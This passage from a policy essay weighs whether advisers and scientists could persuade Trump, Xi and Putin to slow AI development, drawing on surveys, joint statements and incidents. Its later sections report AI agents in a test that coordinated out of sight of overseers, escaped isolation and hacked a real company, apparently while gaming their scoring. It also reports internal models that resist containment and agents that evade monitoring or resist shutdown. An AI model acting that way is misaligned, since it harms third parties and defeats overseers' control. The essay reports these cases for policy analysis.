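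Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who sits on Xue's committee and advised the UN secretary-general, is the bluntest of the four in public. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction because people had found no way to protect themselves against its use of human weaknesses. He added that current systems only seemed intelligent. His speech shows that a Chinese scientist can discuss extinction in a very public forum without losing his position.

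Fu Ying, a retired diplomat and former deputy foreign minister, founded Tsinghua CISS and led the Chinese side of its dialogue with Brookings. At a meeting in Paris in February 2025, she said she regretted that US–China relations were deteriorating just when the science needed cooperation. She knows more than the scientists do about how Chinese ministries work, but as a former diplomat, she has reason to say things abroad that suit her government.

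All four are connected with the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched around the same Paris summit as the country's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. It brings together existing bodies, including Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab and Yao's own institute. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment described it in 2025 as a coalition that mainly represented China in discussions abroad. It had government support, but no evident power to demand a company's model or delay a release. It hoped to advise the government, but it was unclear whether ministers would listen. An American delegation that met the association would be talking to China's best experts, but not necessarily to anyone who could make commitments on China's behalf.

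Expert influence is easier to find in technical documents. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee issued the second version of a national framework for AI safety, which made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Specialists write such documents and officials approve them. But the framework is advisory, and it could have been issued without Xi reading it.

Other advisers put development first. Zhu Songchun, the head of the state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, proposed in 2023 that China give general AI the priority it once gave to nuclear weapons and satellites. He sits on the country's main political advisory body, so he too has an official platform. Security officials also warn about AI, but for different reasons. RTL Today reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition".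 He warned that foreign powers could use it to threaten social order, and named Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model as dangerous hacking tools. As minister, Chen almost certainly has better access to Xi than any professor does, and his warnings give Xi at least as much reason to catch up as to slow down.

### What Xi means by control

MIRI wants a halt, so it has a reason to be optimistic when interpreting the Chinese statements it has collected. But the statements are real, and American readers who assume that Chinese leaders never think about loss of control should take them seriously.

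Xi's remarks of July 2026 largely repeated his earlier statements, so they are less of a turning point than they may look. The four measures he called for, including new laws and emergency response, are the same ones he listed at the Politburo session in April 2025. His promise that AI will always remain under human control goes back at least to October 2023, when he announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that included it, and he repeated it to Trump in Shenzhen. A sceptic can say that Xi is reciting an approved formula. MIRI can reply that he has kept to it for three years, including years when Washington showed little interest, so he did not adopt it just to please the Americans.

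The word "controllable" is also ambiguous. In April 2025 Xi used it to describe safe AI, and he also called for "self-reliant and controllable" chips and software, meaning ones that foreigners could not cut off. A third sense is political, because China requires chatbots to avoid output that threatens the party's authority. "Human control" is clearer, but it can still mean that a person approves a missile launch, that an engineer can shut down a model, or that a censor restricts what a chatbot says.

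Domestic policy would be stronger evidence of Xi's views. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety, and a study guide for officials warned against pursuing growth at the expense of safety. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who previously ran Xi's office, said at Davos in January 2025 that nobody could press the accelerator confidently without knowing that the brakes worked. Because these statements came from people close to Xi, and the first two addressed a Chinese audience, he probably regards unsafe AI as a real problem. But China has not capped AI training, and companies such as Alibaba openly pursue superintelligence.

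Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reported that many of Beijing's policy advisers doubt that AGI is close. That doubt makes China less likely to race to build it, but it also makes the risk of losing control seem less urgent. A leader whose advisers think superintelligence is decades away can sincerely promise human control and still see no need for an early halt. Treaty advocates would need Xi to believe that the technology is both near and dangerous. Yao and Zeng may be telling him something like this, but there is no public evidence that he has accepted it.

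### The bank that hosts Putin

The best evidence about advice to Putin comes from AI Journey, an annual conference held by the state-controlled bank Sber. Kommersant's *Путин выступил на пленарном заседании AI Journey в Москве* (2026) reports that he spoke there on 26 November 2026, and he has appeared there often. Sber helped to draft Russia's first national AI strategy in 2019, which is substantial evidence that the bank can shape policy. Its head, German Gref, was Putin's economy minister in the 2000s. RBC's *Путин пошутил, что Греф станцует на следующей конференции AI Journey* reports Putin joking that Gref might dance at the next conference, which is slight evidence that the two are on good terms.

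Putin's speech focused on dependence on foreigners. He said Russia must avoid a situation in which someone abroad presses a button and everything stops working, and reminded the audience how Western partners had left Russian businesses in difficulty. Kommersant also reports that he warned that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of people. He wanted Russian institutions to digitise more material for training, and the state and companies to build data centres together. He asked for an updated national strategy and, according to the Russian magazine Profile, warned about employees using AI tools at work without permission. According to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), he also promised to spread AI throughout the economy and people's lives.

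These priorities suit Sber, which builds Russian models and would gain from policies that favour them over foreign ones. Alexander Vedyakhin, one of Gref's deputies, compared countries that have their own large language models to a new nuclear club. Putin may have learned this way of thinking from the bank, but he was already receptive to it. He had said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and sanctions would make any Russian president worry about foreign technology.

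Scientists are harder to find around Putin. Mikhail Kovalchuk, a physicist whose brother is a close friend of Putin, heads the Kurchatov Institute, the nuclear research centre that Velikhov once ran. He has the kind of access to Putin that Velikhov had to Gorbachev, but is better known for his views on genetics and energy than on limits for AI. In 2020, Moscow State University chose Katerina Tikhonova, widely reported to be Putin's daughter, to lead an AI institute. She has no prominent public record on limits for AI. Russian companies adopted a voluntary code of AI ethics in 2021. It offers guidance on using AI and calls for human supervision, but does not restrain development.

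Putin himself told the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson in February 2024 that nobody could stop research on AI or genetics, just as nobody could have stopped gunpowder. But he expected states to negotiate rules, as they had for nuclear weapons, once people understood that uncontrolled development threatened them. It is not known who, if anyone, suggested this to him. The idea fits Russia's interests as a nuclear power with weak AI. Putin did not propose any such rules in Shenzhen in November 2026, or in the reported parts of his speech a week later.

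### Who can bring bad news?

A useful adviser can risk displeasing the leader, has little money at stake, and knows enough to be right. None of the three presidents has an obvious source of such advisers.

| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Officials serve at Trump's pleasure, but companies and universities can oppose him in public | Leading scientists work for state universities and institutes | The main adviser on record is a state-controlled bank |
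| Commercial interest | Very strong among company heads and investors, weak in the NSA and testing centre | Weaker among professors, though many institutes depend on state money for AI | Strong, because Sber sells the AI it promotes |
| Freedom to bring bad news | Wide in public, but costly inside government | Some room for warnings about AI, little for criticism of Xi | Very little |

American company heads have an unusual mixture of knowledge and self-interest. Trump asked why business leaders would want regulation that could bankrupt them, and implied that they must have a hidden motive. They might have one, since costly rules can keep smaller competitors out. But Amodei's warning is more credible than Huang's reassurance, because the slowdown Amodei asked for would affect his own company, while Nvidia sells more chips if nobody slows down. The companies' warnings about China are less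 credible for the same reason, since they help the companies get contracts and data centres.

Trump also punishes people for bad news. In August 2025 he dismissed the head of the government's labour statistics office hours after it published weak employment figures. In September 2026 he mocked Amodei for "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and called opponents of AI traitors. The government had already temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. Yet Amodei was back at the White House 15 days later and repeated his warning to reporters. Advisers inside the government, such as officials at the testing centre, see the most evidence but are the least free to discuss it, because they would have much less protection than Amodei if they contradicted the president in public.

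Chinese scientists can warn about AI, because Xi has said that it needs control, and several do so more bluntly than American officials. They would take a much greater risk by saying that his own plans for the technology were reckless. In early 2020 the police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus. Local officials had wanted to avoid trouble, and national leaders lost time as a result. Managers at a Chinese laboratory might be similarly reluctant to report trouble if an engineer saw a model evade its controls. If the warning did reach Xi, though, he could act on it faster than Trump could, much as Gorbachev was able to act quickly once Velikhov had persuaded him.

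Russia is probably the worst of the three countries in which to bring a leader unwelcome news. Shortly before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, state television showed Putin humiliating the head of his foreign intelligence service for hesitating to give the answer Putin wanted. Since then, Russian courts have convicted of treason several physicists who worked on hypersonic flight, although colleagues had insisted that they shared only published research. Russian AI scientists therefore have good reason to avoid foreign contacts like those through which Soviet physicists learned that their leaders could safely compromise.

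The people with the best access mostly warn their leaders about foreigners. American intelligence officials fear that China will steal the means to break encryption. Chen Yixin fears American AI models that can hack, and Putin fears that foreigners could switch off AI that Russia relies on. Each fear has some basis, and each encourages a country to build more AI of its own. The warning that a country's own laboratories may lose control of their AI comes mainly from company heads whom Trump accuses of conspiracy and from Chinese professors whose influence on Xi nobody outside his circle can measure. No one with known access to Putin is on record as giving him this warning.

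## Do AI scientists agree enough to persuade leaders to slow down?

Scientists who never meet a president can still try to influence one by speaking together through official assessments, joint statements and surveys. Those who have done so broadly agree that nobody knows how to guarantee control over much more capable AI. They agree much less about how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it could come, and whether slowing down would help.

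### Two official assessments

More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, according to Bengio and colleagues. The governments that nominated the report's advisory panel include China but not the United States or Russia, though American scientists have taken part as individuals. The series' senior advisers have included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who has warned for years about losing control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who thinks the fear of superintelligence is mostly misplaced. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua have also advised the series.

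A report with both Russell and Narayanan among its advisers has to be cautious. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the report advises managing risk by using several safeguards at once, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting incidents. No government has announced a limit on training in response. The report has been more useful as a common vocabulary. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggested organising the new US–China dialogue around the report's three categories of risk: misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society.

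The UN's panel is newer and includes Russia. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. Newsday reported that China and Russia voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Two American computer scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, can still sit on it because members serve in a personal capacity. The Chinese members are Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Song Haitao. The Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, has worked for Sber, the bank that hosts Putin's AI speeches. Ukraine abstained and objected to his links with a state-owned bank.

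The panel published its first findings in July, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The members wrote that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. They found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already break them. They also thought that quick international action on shared standards could help prevent a race to the bottom. Experts from all three countries rarely issue a joint warning about loss of control. But they gave no probability, and they did not recommend a slower pace because their mandate keeps them from prescribing policy. Members also did not have to endorse every point.

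Governments have not done much with the findings so far. The panel presented them in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the United States took part at working level, and its speaker talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty. In earlier consultations, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most others ranked safety first. China had already asked the panel to treat capacity as a "core issue". The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

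### Western and Chinese scientists in one room

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a Track 2 dialogue that Yao, Zhang, Russell and Yoshua Bengio started in October 2023. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements. The Chinese signatories include Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Fu Ying, as well as people from the companies Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun. Most of the American signatories are professors, though Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed two of the statements. No signatory represents a Russian institution.

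At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed banning AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that others could verify and an international body to coordinate the checking.

The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, focused on the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell among the signatories. They warned that groups with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and to write those thresholds into law. The English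 text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the risks ahead. The scientists may have chosen misuse because governments were readier to discuss it. If so, they gained a better hearing but said less about the danger that would justify a cap on training.

The dialogues have reached officials, at least in China. The scientists presented the Beijing and Shanghai statements to senior Chinese officials, who the organisers say were enthusiastic about the Beijing one. Wei Kai, who heads the AI institute at a government research academy, signed the Shanghai statement. None of the red lines has become a public rule in either country. Trump's June 2026 order on testing before release resembles part of the London statement, but it relies on the developer's consent, an approach the scientists had considered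 insufficient.

### A call for prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI. The Americans it names include Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. The announcement names nobody from China or Russia.

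More than 100,000 people have since signed, but anyone could sign, so the total is weak evidence of what scientists think. No government has adopted the prohibition. The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. A campaign group paid for the poll, and voters may not care much about opinions they give to pollsters.

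Agreement shrinks when the request gets more specific. The Center for AI Safety's earlier *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, asked only that the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, then the heads of the three leading Western laboratories, all signed it. None of them is among the prominent supporters of the prohibition.

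### What surveys of researchers find

People who sign statements are not a random sample. Katja Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in the largest survey of the field by writing to everyone who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. In late 2023 they received 2,778 replies, from about 15% of those they contacted. They asked respondents about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and worded the question differently for different people.

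| Cause of the catastrophe in the question | Replies | Median estimate | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. The median in the second row, for losing control of AI, is twice the median for AI destroying humanity in any way, even though losing control is only one of those ways and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. Respondents probably had no firm estimate and were influenced by the wording. In the earlier illustration of two racing states, raising the estimate from 5% to 10% lowers the trust each state needs from 93% to 53%, so a president could reach opposite decisions depending on which question the adviser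 had read.

The researchers did not agree on slowing down either. Asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Only about 5% wanted much slower progress. They agreed more on safety research, which around 70% wanted people to prioritise more. The survey predates AI agents that can work alone for a day, so opinions may have changed considerably.

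Severin Field's smaller survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, suggests that experts may disagree partly because some are unfamiliar with AI safety ideas. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them.

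There is little evidence about what Chinese researchers think. In a 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 28 years among respondents who had been undergraduates in China and 76 years among those who had been undergraduates in the United States. Zeng Yi's group later surveyed about a thousand people in China, mostly students and scholars, and most thought human-level AI was possible but expected it after 2050. An American president could not learn from either survey how many Chinese researchers now fear losing control of AI or would support a pause.

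### Where the experts part

Estimates of when superintelligence could arrive differ by decades. According to the Future of Life Institute, leading experts think it is less than ten years away. The UN panel cites a study that found the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, has predicted since 2015 that superintelligence will arrive around 2045, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers. Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI will take decades to change the world, because organisations adopt new technology slowly.

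Slow adoption is a good reason to expect AI to affect jobs gradually, but a weaker reason to expect a gradual approach to superintelligence. A company can use a new model for AI research the day it finishes training it, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it.

AI scientists disagree about loss of control. According to MIRI, Zeng told an audience in April 2026 that there was no scientific evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed the fear of extinction and thinks engineers can build AI whose goals include firm limits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and restricted access, even if a model's goals are imperfect. Those methods work well against one unreliable program but are less reassuring if hundreds of programs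 cooperate to evade the monitors.

Some of the apparent agreement comes from people using "control" in different senses. Zhang Bo, a founder of Chinese AI research, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks behave unpredictably, and his examples of harm were biased decisions and deepfakes. Bengio and colleagues mean a system that nobody can bring back under control. A joint statement can include both views, even though Zhang's problem needs better testing while Bengio's might need a halt.

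Supporters of slowing down say that safety research is behind and needs time. Opponents reply that researchers learn most about safety from the strongest models, that less careful developers will use the time to catch up, and that chips accumulated during a pause will allow a sudden jump in capability afterwards. An agreement that also limited chips would avoid the last problem. Huang has taken both sides. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but said in 2025 that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate, which developers could achieve by speeding up safety work or slowing capability work.

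Some evidence suggests that delay helps defenders. The UN panel reports that developers fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, when only selected organisations had Claude Mythos, compared with 20 or 30 a month in 2025. But Anthropic was delaying the release of a model that already existed, rather than slowing development. Repairing a browser is also easier than finding out whether a model will obey its makers, so a year's delay might do much less to prevent loss of control.

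### Do events persuade where argument does not?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, published its investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on a message board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May and blamed a systemic failure of alignment (making a system pursue the goals its designers intend) and of security, according to Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*.

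Both sides can cite the incident. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, which is closer to cheating in an exam than to seeking power. The test also rewarded hacking. But the agents coordinated to get around restrictions that their developer believed were working, and their target was a real company. Sceptics who expected ordinary monitoring to be enough should now be somewhat less confident, even if the agents were only trying to get a good score.

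White House officials learned of the break-in quickly and were monitoring the case by 23 July, according to Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (2026). B.T.'s *Trumps teknologirådgiver er blevet orienteret om AI-agents hacking* (2026) adds that Trump's top technology adviser had been briefed, and that politicians had proposed a law to let the authorities halt AI models. Trump still called the wider danger a hoax in September, though his accord with the companies that month covered intrusions of this kind. The break-in probably influenced that clause but did not change his view on the pace of development.

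The incident's effect in Beijing is harder to trace. Xi gave his speech about keeping AI under control on 17 July, before the White House said it was following the case, so the speech is poor evidence that the incident influenced him. Xiao cited the incident in September to argue for cooperation, and noted that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai had helped to contain the agents. The break-in is an obvious example of what the new US–China incident channel might cover, but neither government has said it prompted the idea.

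The second piece of evidence comes from Axios, which reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

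A president should take this seriously because these employees have seen the models, but the article would be difficult to act on because it gives no number for "many" and does not publish the tests. Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly responded to it. American intelligence officials already examine some unreleased models, so they may know more than the article contains. Chinese officials have only the article, and could read it as a warning or as an advertisement for American progress.

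Some past events moved leaders because they had visible victims. Fallout that hit a Japanese fishing crew turned voters against nuclear testing, and Gorbachev said the 1986 Chernobyl accident had changed how he thought about nuclear war. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody. Trump's officials could also respond by making laboratories secure their tests better, which was an obvious remedy and much easier than slowing down.

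### Have scientists cried wolf?

A sceptical president can point to plenty of warnings about AI that have not come true so far. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing its full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later without obvious harm. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ them. Nobody paused after the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and civilisation has not collapsed.

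These quiet years should reduce a leader's confidence in a warning of large, near-term danger much more than in a warning of modest, long-term danger. A leader might think it equally likely that there is no danger and that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe over 20 years, spread evenly. Even if the warning is right, there is a 98% chance that four years would pass without a catastrophe, so the leader's confidence in the warning should fall only from 50% to 49.5%. If scientists had instead warned of a 50% chance within five years, it should fall from 50% to about 36%.

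But that defence could excuse almost any forecast. Scientists would be more persuasive if they made predictions that a leader can check soon. The London signatories did this when they predicted that cyberattack abilities would spread within a year, by April 2027. Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk* reports a similar warning in June from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies, who said AI could reshape cyber capabilities within months. Experts have also expected progress to be too slow. According to the UN panel, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, significantly earlier than many had predicted.

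### Who profits from the warnings?

Another objection is that the people who understand AI best make money from it. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. This is a fair reason to discount what company heads say, but it also applies to reassurances, such as LeCun's dismissals of the danger while he worked for Meta.

Professors have interests as well. Zhang Bo is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security, and its chief executive signed two IDAIS statements. Bengio founded a non-profit laboratory to build safer AI, and it needs donors. These interests are much smaller than the companies', but they give professors a reason to raise alarm.

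The best reply is to look for people who gave something up to warn about AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. The employees in the Axios report probably hold shares that would lose value if their companies stopped releasing models. Accepting such losses shows that these people are sincere, but they could still be wrong, so a president would also need to see the tests that worried them.

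### One assessment for two governments

Correct advice to one government can still fail, because a US president who accepts it should race anyway if he expects Xi to. In the earlier illustration, a leader who put the danger at 10% needed to be 53% confident that the other side would slow down before doing so himself.

Suppose both leaders receive the same assessment that the danger is 10%, and each knows the other has received it. If each sees a 70% chance that the other accepts the assessment, and a 90% chance that a leader who accepts it will keep a promise to slow down, each can be 63% confident that the other will slow down, and should do the same. If the chance of acceptance is only 55%, that confidence falls to about 50%, and both should race. So the assessment must convince each leader, and each must also expect it to convince the other. A secret briefing in Washington cannot create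 that expectation. Beijing might take an American warning as a trick to hold China back, since each government has accused the other side of spreading fear.

The UN panel is well designed to inform rival governments because, as the United Nations points out, it gives its assessments to every member state at the same time. But its evidence is limited, and its members complain that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. The most worrying evidence may come from unreleased American models, which Chinese scientists cannot examine. An assessment based on public evidence could therefore leave Xi less alarmed than officials in Washington.

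Scientists from both countries could get around part of this by running the same tests on an open model, which neither government would have to hand over. They might check whether it evades monitoring or resists being shut down, and publish the results jointly. The results would be slightly out of date, because open models lag behind the best closed ones, but it would be hard for either side to call them propaganda. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) already lists ways of assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority. The practical difficulty is getting researchers together. Xiao writes that American and Chinese researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that some need assurance that attending will not make later travel harder.

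Environmental treaties show that scientific agreement can help persuade governments and companies to act, but is not always enough. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists concluded that man-made chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, and within two weeks DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making them. Governments had agreed to cut production the year before, and they tightened the limits in 1990. On climate change, governments have received joint scientific reports since 1990, but global emissions have kept rising. Scientists agreed in both cases, but industry could replace the ozone-destroying chemicals fairly cheaply, while most of the world economy ran on fossil fuels. Advanced AI has no cheap substitute that would give a government the same military and commercial advantages, so even with a much stronger scientific consensus, leaders would have to sacrifice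 some of those advantages to slow down.
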